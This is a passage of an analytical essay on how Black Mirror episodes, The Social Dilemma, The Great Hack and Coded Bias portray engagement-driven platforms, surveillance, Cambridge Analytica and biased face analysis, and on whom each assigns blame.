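### Whether leaving out the villain helped

"Nosedive" has no evil executive or talking algorithm, and Inkstick points out that the government barely appears in it. If stories mislead people by inventing a villain, this one should have been fairly safe, yet journalists linked it to the Chinese government. Brooker saw the difference, and said that state control made the Chinese plans feel even more sinister than the system in his episode.

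This was probably easier because "Nosedive" leaves open who runs the ratings. A journalist could attribute them to the Chinese government without contradicting anything on screen, whereas a reader of *The Circle* knows that a Californian company is to blame and will think of Google.

The episode was only partly to blame for the confusion. The 2014 plan was vague, some cities were experimenting with scores, and the English word "credit" suggested an American-style credit score. Western newspapers would probably have exaggerated the system even without the episode. *Black Mirror* gave them a vivid picture, but there is no good measure of how many people it misled.

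The comparison also changed the story's subject. In the episode, ordinary people ruin Lacie by protecting their own scores, and the audience in Toronto laughed because they recognized themselves. The headlines were instead about a foreign government doing this to its citizens, with no part for the reader. Daum worries that a caricature of China makes anything less extreme seem acceptable, so people in democracies become less wary of the subtler, more comfortable forms of control that their own companies use.

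## "Hated in the Nation" and "Smithereens": makers who cannot stop what they built, 2016 to 2019

"Hated in the Nation", the last episode of *Black Mirror*'s third season, came out on the same day as "Nosedive" in October 2016. It too begins with ordinary people using their phones to judge others, but here the judgments lead to deaths, and there is a culprit. Charlie Brooker wrote the episode and James Hawes directed it. They worked together again on "Smithereens" (2019), about a man who takes a hostage in order to speak to the founder of a social network. In both stories, people who built a system want to stop it but say they can't.

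### Bees, faces and a hashtag

"Hated in the Nation" takes place in a near future without bees. A company called Granular has built robotic replacements, Autonomous Drone Insects (ADIs), and the British government has released them to pollinate plants. Detective Karin Parke investigates the death of Jo Powers, a journalist who had received widespread online abuse for an article about a disability activist's suicide. Powers apparently cut her own throat, but the autopsy reveals an ADI in the pain center of her brain. A rapper who insulted a young fan on television then also dies with an ADI in his head.

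Parke's trainee, Blue Coulson, traces the deaths to a hashtag, #DeathTo. Automated accounts have been spreading a video that announces a "Game of Consequences". People post the hashtag with a name, and the person named most often that day dies. The next person chosen is Clara Meades, over a disrespectful photograph at a war memorial. Police take her to a safe house, but a swarm of drones surrounds it and one gets in through an extractor fan.

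The drones can find Meades because they recognize faces, an ability they don't need for pollination. Rasmus Sjoberg of Granular admits that the government funded the project on condition that it could use the drones to watch the public. Garrett Scholes, a programmer who worked on the system, has hijacked it. He once saved the life of his colleague and flatmate, Tess Wallander, when she attempted suicide after many people attacked her online.

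The daily killings turn out to be bait to get people to post the hashtag, so that Scholes can collect their phones' identification numbers. Investigators find a hard drive he left behind, which seems to offer a way to shut the swarm down. Parke suspects a trap, but Shaun Li of the National Crime Agency goes ahead. The drones stop briefly, then kill all 387,036 people who used the hashtag.

The daily count works like an engagement score with only one term, adding one for each post whatever the writer meant. A primary school teacher who used the hashtag against Powers, and also sent her a cake with an insult iced on it, tells the police she thought it was a harmless game. Her post counts the same as one from someone who wanted Powers dead, much as a feed's formula counts comments regardless of why people write them.

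No single post decides who dies, either. Suppose 50,000 people name Meades and 30,000 name the runner-up. As many as 19,999 of the 50,000 could delete their posts and Meades would still die. Each can truthfully say that their own post made no difference, even though together they chose her. This excuse gets weaker once the news reports that the deaths are real, because people keep playing, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer rises to the top of the list.

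### The crowd, the company, the state and the killer

The crowd gave Scholes his list of targets, although he could have written one himself. His swarm of pollinators could tell Meades from anyone else only because the state had demanded surveillance. A review on Melbourne Law School's website, *Black Mirror's "Hated in the Nation"*, treats facial recognition as the weapon. Granular built the machines, accepted the government's condition and failed to keep out an insider. *On Killer Bees and GCHQ*, a chapter in a book on the series, discusses both covert government drones and the risk that hostile actors will hijack a backdoor. The two are connected in the plot because anyone who gets into the system can use its hidden capability.

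Without Scholes, the abuse and the surveillance would have continued, but the drones would have killed nobody. The abuse alone nearly killed Wallander. Scholes wrote the rules of the game and intended to kill, which most of the players did not. "Hated in the Nation" is therefore about harm done by many people, but it has one schemer at its center, which makes the story easier to follow and less like ordinary life online.

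Scholes also believes that everyone who joins in is fully guilty. Three people chosen by the daily count die on screen, and he executes about 129,000 users for each of them. The philosophical chapter *Hated in the Nation and #DeathTo* (2020) draws on John Rawls and Hannah Arendt to explore when an online trial might be adequate. Both the game and Scholes's verdict on its players fail any plausible test, because the accused cannot answer the charge and every offense carries the same sentence.

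He spares the company that ran the social network. Lawford-Smith and Megarry (2021), in *Is There Collective Responsibility for Misogyny Perpetrated on Social Media?*, argue that responsibility for such abuse usually lies with the platform as a corporate agent, because it designs and maintains the place where the abuse happens. Their main example is Twitter, and their typical victims are women in public positions, such as journalists. Powers fits this description, but the detectives spend their time at Granular, and no character like Sjoberg answers for the network where the hashtag trends. Viewers therefore learn much more about the drones' poor security than about why the abuse spread.

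Brooker had been through something similar in 2004, when his joke in *The Guardian* about the assassins of American presidents drew a wave of violent messages. He later compared the experience to having an ominous cloud overhead, and the script likens online shaming to weather. When an interviewer asked whether policing Twitter was the solution, he said he didn't know. He thought people should be more accountable but found it hard to see how that could happen without the law. In Vox, Emily VanDerWerff suggested that Scholes could be a stand-in for Brooker, as a man with grand ideas who forces others to think about the darker side of technology.

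### What Smithereen knows about Chris

"Smithereens" contains no invented technology, and Brooker set it in 2018, a year before its release. Chris Gillhaney, played by Andrew Scott, drives for a ride-hailing app and waits every day outside the London office of Smithereen, a social network much like Twitter. When Jaden, a young man in a suit, says he works there, Chris kidnaps him at gunpoint, then learns that he is an intern in his first week. Police chase the car into a field. Chris threatens to shoot Jaden unless he can speak to Billy Bauer, Smithereen's founder and chief executive.

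The demand reaches Penelope Wu, the chief operating officer in California, whose staff start looking Chris up. Refinery29's *Black Mirror Season 5, Episode 2 Recap* (2019) lists what they find. They use his phone number to find his account, which shows his photographs, his posts and the total time he has spent on the app. Nobody has ever blocked him, and "great", "love" and "mum" are among his most frequent words. They learn from old posts that his fiancée, Tamsin, died after a crash with a drunk driver. They also listen to him through his phone while he is on hold. Goomba Stomp's *Smithereens Tries (and Fails) to Recapture Black Mirror's Old Magic* points out that the police would need a warrant to do that.

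The British police learn much less than the company, and more slowly. Victoria Turk of *Wired* thought it unrealistic that the company would get involved at all, since real companies tend to stay out of police work.

Despite this detail, the staff don't know why Chris is there. The old posts blame the drunk driver, but Chris was driving the other car and had glanced down at a Smithereen notification just before the collision. The company's records presumably include that glance, but nobody understands what it meant until Chris tells Bauer. A history of clicks and words is a poor guide to why a man is sitting in a field with a gun, though it may be a good guide to what he will open next.

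The eavesdropping also nearly gets someone killed. Chris falsely tells Jaden that the gun is fake. Smithereen's staff, listening in, believe him and tell the police. Two teenagers overhear the police and post the news on Smithereen, also believing it to be true. Chris, who has noticed officers closing in, reads the post on his phone and fires into the air to prove that the gun is real.

### The call

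Bauer, played by Topher Grace, is in the Utah desert on a ten-day silent retreat. When he finally calls, he recites the company's talking points until Chris shouts at him to speak like a human being. Chris then describes the crash and offers it as user feedback for the next update.

Bauer replies that it "wasn't supposed to be like this". Kleinman's *'Black Mirror' Season 5, Episode 2 "Smithereens" Says What Zuckerberg Won't* reproduces much of his speech, in which he likens the product to a crack pipe and to a Las Vegas casino with its doors sealed. He says a whole department tweaks it to be that way "on purpose" and that it has "dopamine targets". He calls himself a frontman and says there is "nothing I can do to stop it".

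Chris isn't interested and cuts him off. He intends to release Jaden and then kill himself. Jaden tries to save him by taking the gun away, and the police, who see only a struggle, fire into the car. People around the world glance at the news on their phones and carry on with their day. Brooker told Den of Geek, in *Black Mirror season 5*, that he wanted the event to end up as a piece of confetti on strangers' timelines.

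### What a founder can explain

Bauer explains more about the business of engagement in a few sentences than either of Eggers's founders does. The A.V. Club's *Black Mirror steers into a skid, with mixed results* summarizes his complaint as one about "money people" who kept demanding more engagement, while TV Insider's *'Black Mirror' Holds Viewers Hostage in 'Smithereens'* emphasizes the advertisers. Spelled out, the process would go roughly like this. Investors want revenue to grow, and it comes from advertisers, who pay for attention. Managers therefore give a department a target for attention. Its staff try out changes and keep the ones that raise the number, so a designer whose notifications are harder to ignore does well at the next review. Those notifications can lead a driver to look down at his phone on a dark road even if nobody involved wanted that.

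The founder in "Smithereens" remembers the product before the targets, so he can describe how it changed. A scheming company would show this drift less well, because its leaders would want the outcome from the start. A talking algorithm could act out the pursuit of a target, but the story would need another scene for the person who set it. In Shepherd's *Charlie Brooker interview* (2019), the producer Annabel Jones talked about the same kind of drift. Her example was the number on a phone's home screen that counts unread emails, one of many small changes that nobody announces.

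Brooker got the idea for Bauer from Jack Dorsey, then the head of Twitter, who had tweeted about going on a silent retreat and received replies complaining about Nazis on his site. In *Charlie Brooker* (Gorton, 2019), he described Bauer as "struggling to be at the helm" of something that had "morphed" in a way Bauer didn't see coming. The episode has no talking algorithm, but in the same interview its producer, Jones, described the apps as having a desire, saying they are addictive "because they want to be loved".

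The phrase "dopamine targets" is slightly misleading. A phone can record taps and viewing time but not brain chemistry, so a real department would have a target for engagement. Both that phrase and "on purpose" make the staff sound as if they aim directly at addiction. This is awkward for Bauer because his speech then offers two explanations, one in which a well-meant product drifted out of control and another in which he runs a company with a department whose job is to make people dependent. Gorton quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who supported the second explanation in 2017 when he said that he and other founders "understood this consciously" and went ahead.

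The story may not be entirely serious about blaming the phone. Brooker told Den of Geek that the notification behind the crash was almost the last part of the plot he thought of. He started with Hayley, a woman from Chris's grief group who is trying to get into her dead daughter's account on another network, Persona. The A.V. Club's reviewer suggested that Chris, Hayley and Bauer all badly want a cause to point to, and noted that Chris could just as well have been fiddling with the radio when he crashed. In a second Den of Geek interview, *Black Mirror season 5's Charlie Brooker*, Brooker called Chris's rant about phones almost a sarcastic version of *Black Mirror*, from "an unhinged guy waving his fist at the App Store".

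### Whether Bauer is as helpless as he says

Several critics thought the episode was too easy on Bauer. The A.V. Club's review found its portrayal of a well-meaning founder in over his head "a little too gentle" for 2019. Goomba Stomp called the criticism of Silicon Valley toothless and the ending a cop-out in which "everybody and nobody are responsible". The Outline's *Topher Grace should only play villains* pointed out that Bauer apologizes, sighs and goes back to meditating. It described him as selfish and clueless, which can do as much damage as malice.

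Bauer's own actions that afternoon support the critics. He calls Chris against the advice of his executives and the FBI. He gets the number instantly by switching on what he calls "God mode", as Rice Media describes. According to The Independent, he considers this one of the few privileges of his position. After the call, he does Chris a last favor by persuading another company, Persona, to give Hayley her dead daughter's password.

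But these are all exceptions for one person, and changing the product for everyone would be harder. If Bauer abolished the targets, revenue might fall and the investors might replace him. That would be a good reason for his despair, but the episode shows no investors, and Bauer never gives an order that his staff refuse. In "Hated in the Nation", Sjoberg watches his controls stop working, whereas the only evidence that Bauer has lost control is that he says so. Grace told Vulture he wasn't sure the character was as trapped as he claims. Grace also told TheWrap, in *'Black Mirror': How Topher Grace Traveled Into the Past for 'Smithereens'*, that such founders really understand publicity.

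Bauer's plan to resign weakens his case further. Fear of dismissal can explain why a chief executive protects a harmful target, but Bauer is leaving anyway, so he could cancel the target on his last day or at least tell the public about it. He may be right that he can't stop it for good, since his successor might bring it back, but he doesn't mention that he could stop it for a while.

Some viewers sympathized with Bauer without excusing real executives. Rice Media's reviewer found him well-intentioned and hoped it wouldn't take a hostage situation for his real counterparts to realize "they are not powerless". Kleinman admired the speech because no serving chief executive would make it, but still took the message to be that technology giants care only about money.

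## The Social Dilemma's control room, 2020

*The Social Dilemma*, an American documentary with acted scenes, shows three men in a control room who represent software. Their job is much like that of the unseen department that Billy Bauer blames in "Smithereens" for making his product addictive. Jeff Orlowski directed the film and wrote it with Davis Coombe and Vickie Curtis. It premiered at the Sundance festival on January 26, 2020, and Netflix released it on September 9, after the filmmakers spent part of the spring adding material on COVID-19. More than 38 million households streamed it in the first month, according to Post Magazine's *Graphics* (2021). Center for Humane Technology's *Behind the Curtain on The Social Dilemma* (2021) later reported an audience of more than 100 million people and two Emmy wins.

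The 94-minute film interviews people who worked at companies such as Google, Facebook and Twitter, and between the interviews it tells a story about a fictional American family. When the teenage son looks at his phone, the film often cuts to the control room on the other side of the screen. The interviews and the story were difficult to fit together. In Moveable Fest's *Jeff Orlowski on How Society Got Too Entangled*, the director explained that an artist sketched all the acted scenes and the team edited the sketches into the documentary before shooting them. Whenever the interviews changed, the writers had to rework the family's story.

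### The family and the three men

The control-room scenes are about Ben (Skyler Gisondo), who is on his school's soccer team. His sister Isla (Sophia Hammons) is 11 and already attached to her phone, while their older sister Cassandra (Kara Hayward) doesn't have one. Their mother (Barbara Gehring) and stepfather (Chris Grundy) are worried but don't really understand the problem. In a separate storyline, Isla posts selfies, reads a comment that her ears are too large and cries in front of a mirror.

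Vincent Kartheiser, best known as Pete Campbell in *Mad Men*, plays all three men who represent the software. They stand at a control board and watch a glowing figure of Ben. *The Social Dilemma (AI manipulates Ben)*, an entry in the Machine Vision database of artworks and stories, notes that the software appears as real humans and the human as a hologram. A review in Seven Days compared the men to an evil version of the emotions in *Inside Out*.

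Each man has one of the three goals that Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, says many technology companies pursue. Engagement keeps Ben scrolling, Growth brings him back and gets him to invite friends, and Advertising makes money from his attention. A fan transcript on Scraps from the Loft (2020) labels some of the men's lines by color, others by job, and many only as "AI". It identifies yellow as Advertising, and the dialogue suggests that blue is Engagement and green is Growth.

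Ben's app is also invented. Motion Awards' *The Social Dilemma Mass FX Visual Effects Showcase Reel* (2021) describes it as what a "mega platform" combining all the major ones might be like. This lets the men use his messages, videos, location and calendar together, although a real teenager's data would probably be spread across several rival companies.

### Nudges, auctions and an ellipsis

When the men first appear, Ben is scrolling more slowly and nearing the end of his average session. They show him fewer advertisements and fewer posts from friends and family, and test a video of people's most spectacular failures. It works, so they line up another and put a sneaker advertisement in front of it. Most of this matches real practice. Platforms measure how long people stay, predict which video will hold them and adjust the "ad load", the number of advertisements among the posts. However,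 companies generally set rules for large groups of users. Tim Kendall, once Facebook's director of monetization, says in the film that the company talked about having dials for growth and advertising, and gives the example of wanting more users in Korea.

In the next scene Ben is at school, where a friend is urging him to talk to a girl called Rebecca. The men see from his calendar that he is on a break, so they send a notification that his friend Tyler has joined and suggest that Ben wave. He looks at his phone. GPS shows that Rebecca is close by, and they show him one of her posts, which keeps him looking at the phone while she is within speaking distance. Then Advertising holds an auction. Deep Fade hair wax wins from among 468 bidders, at 3.262 cents for an impression (one showing of an advertisement).

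Advertisers usually quote such prices per thousand impressions, so this one would be $32.62. The hair wax company has bought only one chance to show Ben an advertisement, although Advertising announces that he has sold Ben. Software on real platforms routinely runs auctions like this while a page loads, using bids and target audiences that advertisers entered earlier. It usually also factors in how likely the user is to respond, so the highest bidder can lose. The filmmakers invented the number of bidders and the exact price.

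The business depends on running Ben's feed without people watching him, because no company could afford the three men at that price. If he saw 100 advertisements a day at 3.262 cents each, he would bring in $3.26 a day, which is less than one of the men would earn in half an hour at the US federal minimum wage.

Back in class, Ben comments on Rebecca's post. While she writes a reply, the men activate an ellipsis to show him that she is typing, so that he will wait. When he hesitates over his own next comment they offer him emojis, and he picks the fire. (One of the men had been hoping for the eggplant.)

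Real apps have typing indicators and suggest emojis, but a typing indicator is not part of a recommender. It normally appears whenever the other person types, whether or not the user is about to leave, because a designer decided that everyone should see it. Jeff Seibert, a former Twitter executive, gives a similar example in the film when he asks why an email about a tagged photo doesn't include the photo. Leaving it out makes people open the app. The control room presents such decisions, which designers made once for millions of people, as tricks that someone is playing on Ben at that moment.

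### Losing Ben

The men lose sight of Ben at a family dinner when his mother locks the phones in a Kitchen Safe, a real product that consists of a plastic box with a timer. The writers added it after learning that Kendall had used one to keep away from his phone. Isla smashes the box open, and Ben's screen breaks. His mother offers to replace it if he can leave his phone alone for a week, and he accepts.

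The men are baffled. Growth wonders whether he overwhelmed Ben with friends and family, and someone else suggests that there were too many advertisements. Using three characters instead of a single villain works well because they can argue about goals that can conflict in practice. More advertisements, for example, earn money today but may drive people away.

The control-room characters' alarm at losing Ben is invented. Bekavac and Mayer's audit found that ranking on X begins when a user opens the timeline, so a system like that would have nothing to rank while Ben is away. Other programs may select notifications for absent users, but they would do so for everyone on a list, and one boy's absence wouldn't cause a crisis.

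The men switch to "resurrection mode". Real growth teams use the word "resurrected" for lapsed users who come back, typically after a longer absence than Ben's. The men have already tried telling him about tagged photos, invitations, current events and a message from Rebecca. Now Growth looks for people who resemble him.

### 13,694 people and two percentages

Growth finds 13,694 people behaving just like Ben in his region and calls them his "psychometric doppelgangers". Real recommenders do learn from similar users, but the number of lookalikes depends on how similar users must be to count, and many models make predictions without compiling such a list. "Psychometric" also suggests a personality test rather than a record of past behavior.

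Engagement then calculates that videos from a political movement, the Extreme Center, have a 62.3% chance of producing "long-term engagement". If this figure came only from the 13,694 people, about 8,530 of them had kept watching such videos and about 5,160 had not, but no one could tell from the percentage which group Ben would join.

The men decide that 62.3% is not good enough to lead with. Growth remembers Ana, whose posts Ben liked for months before he suddenly stopped. He estimates a 92.3% chance that a notification about her will bring Ben back, and Engagement adds her new boyfriend to the notification. Ben picks up his phone before the week is over.

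Choosing the option with the higher number resembles what a ranking program does, but these two numbers predict different things. One is the chance that Ben comes back and the other is the chance that he stays interested for a long time. To compare them, a company has to decide how much each outcome is worth. Suppose it gives a return visit a weight of 1 and long-term engagement a weight of 2. Counting only the two predictions in the scene:

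Notification about Ana: 1 × 0.923 = 0.923

Extreme Center video: 2 × 0.623 = 1.246

The video would now come first. The men never discuss weights, so the choice of Ana seems to depend only on Ben, but it also depends on what the company wants most.

The 92.3% also doesn't measure the notification's effect, because Ben used his phone constantly and might have given in without it. If his chance of returning that evening was already 80%, the notification would add only 12.3 percentage points. Measuring the actual effect would require an A/B test on absent users.

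A 92.3% prediction about what one boy will do on one evening also makes the software seem much more accurate than Narayanan's low engagement figures suggest, though opening an app after a notification is not the same as responding to a post.

A real system could find the pattern with Ana without any record that she was Ben's girlfriend, as long as people who had once liked everything somebody posted, and then stopped, tended to open notifications about that person. In "Smithereens" the company has Chris's records but doesn't know what a glance at a notification meant to him. Kartheiser's characters seem to know why the news about Ana will hurt Ben, which makes the scene much crueler than a real system's calculation.

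### Whether the feed is good for Ben

The men are delighted to have Ben back. Advertising wants to get back to making money. Growth talks about connecting Ben with the entire world, and Engagement talks about giving him access to information. Both sound like company mission statements. Growth then asks whether the other two ever wonder if the feed is good for Ben, and they both say no. Growth chuckles and drops the subject, and the song "I Put a Spell on You" begins.

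The other two say only that they never wonder whether the feed is bad for Ben, not that it is. This is a reasonable way to dramatize a formula with no term for his welfare. Curtis, one of the film's writers, called the real algorithm "radically indifferent" in Connecticut College's piece *The Social Dilemma* and said it does not know that it is interacting with people.

But somebody who understands the question and laughs knows that Ben could come to harm and carries on anyway, so people can reasonably blame him. The software's indifference is different, because it computes a weighted sum without any knowledge that Ben could be harmed. The scene accurately shows what the software leaves out, but makes the omission look like callousness.

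Real employees do ask Growth's question. Earlier in the film, Harris recalls sending colleagues at Google a presentation about the company's moral responsibility for the effects of its designs. Later that day, about 400 people were viewing it at once, and he heard that co-founder Larry Page had been told about it in three meetings, but then nothing happened. Growth's doubt has no effect either, but Google had managers who could have acted on the presentation. The control room has no managers, so the film doesn't show who decided to disregard Ben's welfare.

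The flat "no" also makes the system cruder than those of the large platforms, whose formulas include some corrections to engagement. A more realistic answer to Growth might have been that the formula had a term for that, with a small weight.

### The Extreme Center

Ben soon starts skipping soccer practice to watch a vlogger from the Extreme Center, a movement with no visible program beyond the claim that everyone else is lying. With that name, the film avoids pointing at the left or the right. Cassandra tells him it's propaganda. The men once used Rebecca's posts to keep Ben on his phone, but when she invites him at school to get a snack before practice, he is so absorbed in a video that he barely responds, and she leaves.

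Advertising runs another auction with 840 bidders, and a weapons manufacturer pays 4.35 cents, a third more than the hair wax company did. The film seems to imply that Ben becomes more valuable as his politics become more extreme. Real ad prices depend partly on how many advertisers want to reach an audience, but the film offers no evidence that radicalization raises them. Prices in the film don't rise steadily either, since a later auction brings in only 3.4 cents.

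Engagement suggests promoting rallies near Ben, and Growth has found him a new vlogger. Ben goes to a rally. Opponents of the movement also turn up, and the crowd becomes violent. Cassandra comes looking for him, and police order them both to the ground and detain them.

None of the three men planned this. They promoted a rally because Ben was likely to be interested in it, and they would presumably have promoted a harmless event for the same reason. The movement made the videos, advertisers paid to appear beside them, and two angry crowds came to the same street, which makes this a decent example of diffuse harm. However, apart from the vlogger, the audience barely meets anyone else involved, and it spends much more time with Kartheiser's characters. The New Republic called the personified algorithm the film's only villain.

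After the arrest, Growth proposes recommending the Flat Earth Football Club to Ben. Engagement tells him not to show Ben sports, because Ben doesn't engage with them. Ben was on the soccer team until the videos took over his afternoons. The joke is that the men treat a change they helped cause as a fact about his tastes, which is how the feedback loop Lerman describes would look from inside the control room.

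### How the interviews and the drama work together

The film often follows an acted scene with an interview that seems to confirm it. After the hair wax auction, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that when two people connect online, a third is paying to manipulate them, as the audience has just seen happen to Ben and Rebecca. Later, Harris describes a human brain up against thousands of engineers and supercomputers, and asks who is going to win. The film then cuts to one of the men asking how they are losing.

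The line between interview and drama is sometimes unclear. During the first control-room scene, Harris explains how companies use their models of people and switches to the first person, saying "I can predict" what will keep someone watching. The transcript attributes these words to Harris, but Machine Vision quotes them under the scene in which the AI manipulates Ben.

The film also corrects itself during the search for Ben. Between the switch to resurrection mode and the line about 13,694 people, Justin Rosenstein, who helped invent Facebook's like button, says that even talking about "an AI" is just a metaphor. He describes enormous rooms of computers running many different programs. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil then points out that algorithms are designed around somebody's definition of success, and Seibert explains that people give the computer a goal and it learns how to reach it.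 After two more interviewees speak, the film returns to the three men talking about Ben.

A viewer who remembered all this could work out which parts of the control room to disbelieve, but remembering it is hard because the explanations pass quickly and Ben's story continues until the end. Raicu, in *‘The Social Dilemma’ Is a Half-Missed Opportunity*, suspected that some viewers might not even realize the men were AIs.

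The acted scenes also differ from Kendall's account of who controls the dials. Kendall says that Facebook discussed giving Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, control of them. In the acted scenes, Kartheiser's characters, who represent the algorithms, operate a control board designed by the effects studio Mass FX Media. Each character therefore combines a program that makes predictions, the designers who invent features and the executives who set targets. This makes the system easy to follow, but it leaves out the people whom a regulator or an angry parent might want to question.

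The film's largest invention is that anyone discusses Ben. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, mentions 2.7 billion users in his interview. Assigning three men to each user, as the film does for Ben, would take 8.1 billion men, more than the world's population in 2020. Real software runs the same calculations for every user, and most of what happens to Ben would happen without any employee learning his name.

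### What happens to Ben and the men

More posts appear around Ben as the story goes on. At first they float beside him in a few scenes, such as when he leans against a locker. Later they follow him through the house, and HUDS+GUIS's *The Social Dilemma* describes a shot in which they cover his bedroom like animated wallpaper until the room is hard to see. Mass FX made more than 350 posts, including dull ones about dogs and winning a game, so that the feed would look natural.

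The figure in the control room changes too. The Social Dilemma's *FAQ* explains that it represents the digital model a platform builds of each user, which gets more accurate as the company collects more data. MediaCommons' *Documenting the Terrors of Tech* describes a scene in which the figure appears as a puppet, with the men pulling its strings. By the end it looks like the real Ben. A real model has no body and consists largely of numbers. Better data might improve its predictions of his next click without adding any information about why he clicks.

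Near the end, the men start to malfunction and their voices distort. One begins to ask whether it is just him, and somebody says "Poor sucker", presumably about Ben. Harris says that a healthy society depends on getting off this corrosive business model, and the console goes quiet. The three men merge into one, who comes face to face with a human Ben. He sighs and says hello.

The film doesn't explain this. Because it comes among the interviewees' calls for reform, it probably represents a system that has finally recognized its user as a person. But the interviewees are asking companies and lawmakers to change what the software is for, which wouldn't require it to recognize anyone. The algorithm appears to have a change of heart on screen, while the control room still includes nobody from the company.

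## Whom The Great Hack, Coded Bias and The Social Dilemma blame, 2019 to 2020

Two other documentaries of the period show the kinds of people missing from the control room. *The Great Hack*, by Karim Amer and Jehane Noujaim, is about Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used Facebook data to target American voters. It came out on Netflix in July 2019. *Coded Bias*, by Shalini Kantayya, follows Joy Buolamwini, an MIT computer scientist who found that face-analysis software worked badly on her own face. It premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2020, as did *The Social Dilemma*.

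The Cambridge Analytica software in *The Great Hack* helped choose which voters should see a client's advertisements, and most of the programs in *Coded Bias* identify or score people. Neither film is mainly about feeds, but their makers, like those of *The Social Dilemma*, had to find a way to show software on screen and decide whom to hold responsible for it.

| | *The Great Hack* | *Coded Bias* | *The Social Dilemma* |
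|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the harm | One consultancy and its staff, using Facebook's data | Companies, police forces and other institutions | A business model in the interviews, three fictional men in the acted scenes |
| Victims | Voters and elections | People the software misjudges, many of them Black or female | Teenagers, and society as a whole |
| Picture of the software | Personal data with shape and color | A white mask and a narrating voice | Three men at a control board |
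| Remedy | Rights over personal data | Bans, lawsuits and testing before use | Regulation, plus tips for users |

### Cambridge Analytica's methods

*The Great Hack* follows David Carroll, an American professor trying to obtain Cambridge Analytica's data on him, and Carole Cadwalladr, a British journalist who investigated the firm. It also spends a lot of time with Brittany Kaiser, the firm's former business development director. In the trailer, which ZNetwork's *Democracy for Sale* transcribes, Cadwalladr says the firm worked for the Trump and Brexit campaigns and used "information warfare". The Computer History Museum, which held a panel on the film, describes the targets as "persuadables", people whose minds the firm thought it could change with individually tailored advertisements.

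Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began investigating in 2017 and sent Parliament its final account in October 2020. It describes how Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, made a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan used the quiz answers and people's Facebook likes to build a model that could predict the personality of someone who had never taken the quiz. His company supplied data on about 30 million American voters to Cambridge Analytica, which matched them to its own files by name, date of birth and location. The firm then used machine learning to estimate traits such as partisanship and to find groups of similar people whom a campaign might target.

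The ICO found nothing unique in the firm's methods. Most were "well recognised processes", and the firm ran them largely with freely available software. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the firm's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what its leaders were telling the public.

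The ICO also suspected the firm of exaggerating when it claimed to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The largest dataset in the ICO's partial list of the firm's data had 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people. Someone who appeared in every listed dataset with a stated number of data points per person would have had about 4,130, and the Facebook portion covered only 30 million people, or 13% of the 230 million.

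Alec Stapp (2019), in *Seven Things Netflix's 'The Great Hack' Gets Wrong*, a polemic written a year before the ICO finished its investigation, doubts that such targeting could work at all. He quotes Kogan's estimate that the model got all five of a person's personality traits right about 1% of the time. That is a hard test, since a model right 40% of the time on each trait, independently, would also get all five right for only about 1% of people. Stapp's better evidence is a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, in which campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom Americans chose in general elections. This makes it hard to believe the film's claim, which he quotes, that once people each have their own reality it is "relatively easy to manipulate them".

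A campaign can also win by keeping the other side's supporters from voting. Privacy International's *Review of 'The Great Hack' documentary* calls a scene about Trinidad and Tobago one of the film's most convincing. In it, the audience learns that Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL, engineered a youth movement to "increase apathy" so that young Afro-Caribbean people would not vote. The plan, as the review describes it, did not require personality scores.

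The ICO didn't clear the firm either. It couldn't determine whether any part of a campaign had used Kogan's data, but it found evidence suggesting that someone had used similar personality-based models with the Republican National Committee's data. This weakens Stapp's claim, taken from newspaper reports, that the firm's work for Trump involved no psychological profiling. On Brexit, the ICO found only early enquiries and some analysis of party membership data. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that newspapers had treated a letter of limited scope as a general acquittal. It also said that informed investigators had never alleged a connection with the Leave campaigns, which is hard to reconcile with Cadwalladr's line in the trailer.

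Having a single company to blame was useful in practice. The ICO could seize the firm's servers, prosecute SCL and fine Facebook £500,000, and Alexander Nix, an SCL director who had run Cambridge Analytica, was banned from serving as a company director for seven years. Elizabeth Denham (2020), then Information Commissioner, recalled in a blog post on the end of the investigation that the use of personal data had become "a dinner table topic", and she listed the Netflix documentary as one result of that interest.

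The drawback of casting Cambridge Analytica as the villain is that its supposed powers came partly from its own sales pitch. Stapp points out that the firm told prospective clients it was behind two political upsets, and that voters who regretted the results could blame manipulation instead of themselves. If the ICO was right that the firm used ordinary tools, every other consultancy could still use them after it closed. Amnesty International's *'The Great Hack'* (2019) notes that the firm's former chief executive makes a similar point in the film, saying that this is "not just about one company". Privacy International thought the film hinted at the wider trade in personal data, for example by showing a data broker's logo on a slide, but never explained how Cambridge Analytica's story was connected to it.

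### Buolamwini's mask and the error rates

Buolamwini's discovery began with an art project, a mirror meant to put a lion or Serena Williams over her reflection. The software had trouble finding her face until she put on a white mask. A film can show this without a character to represent the software, because the audience can watch it fail. Recommenders rarely produce such a scene. When one works as intended, the screen shows another video, and the user may be happy with it.

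*Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, measured how widespread the problem was. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by gender and skin type. Commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company behind Face++ classified each face as male or female. IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, Face++ 34.5% and Microsoft's 20.8%. No program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. IBM's overall error rate of 12.1% hid much of this gap.

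Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a study they published in 2019. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% at IBM, 4.1% at Face++ and 1.5% at Microsoft. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not included, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast suggests, though it can't prove, that publicly naming companies made them improve. The lower error rates also show that the earlier errors were not inevitable. In the film, Buolamwini answers people who blame the failures on her dark skin by saying that the laws of physics didn't change, but the companies' priorities did.

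Amazon disputed the findings. According to the captions of PBS's *Coded Bias*, one of its vice presidents wrote that facial analysis and facial recognition are completely different technologies, a claim Buolamwini says makes no sense. He was partly right, because guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph. A 31.4% error rate on the first doesn't measure how often the second would pick out the wrong person.

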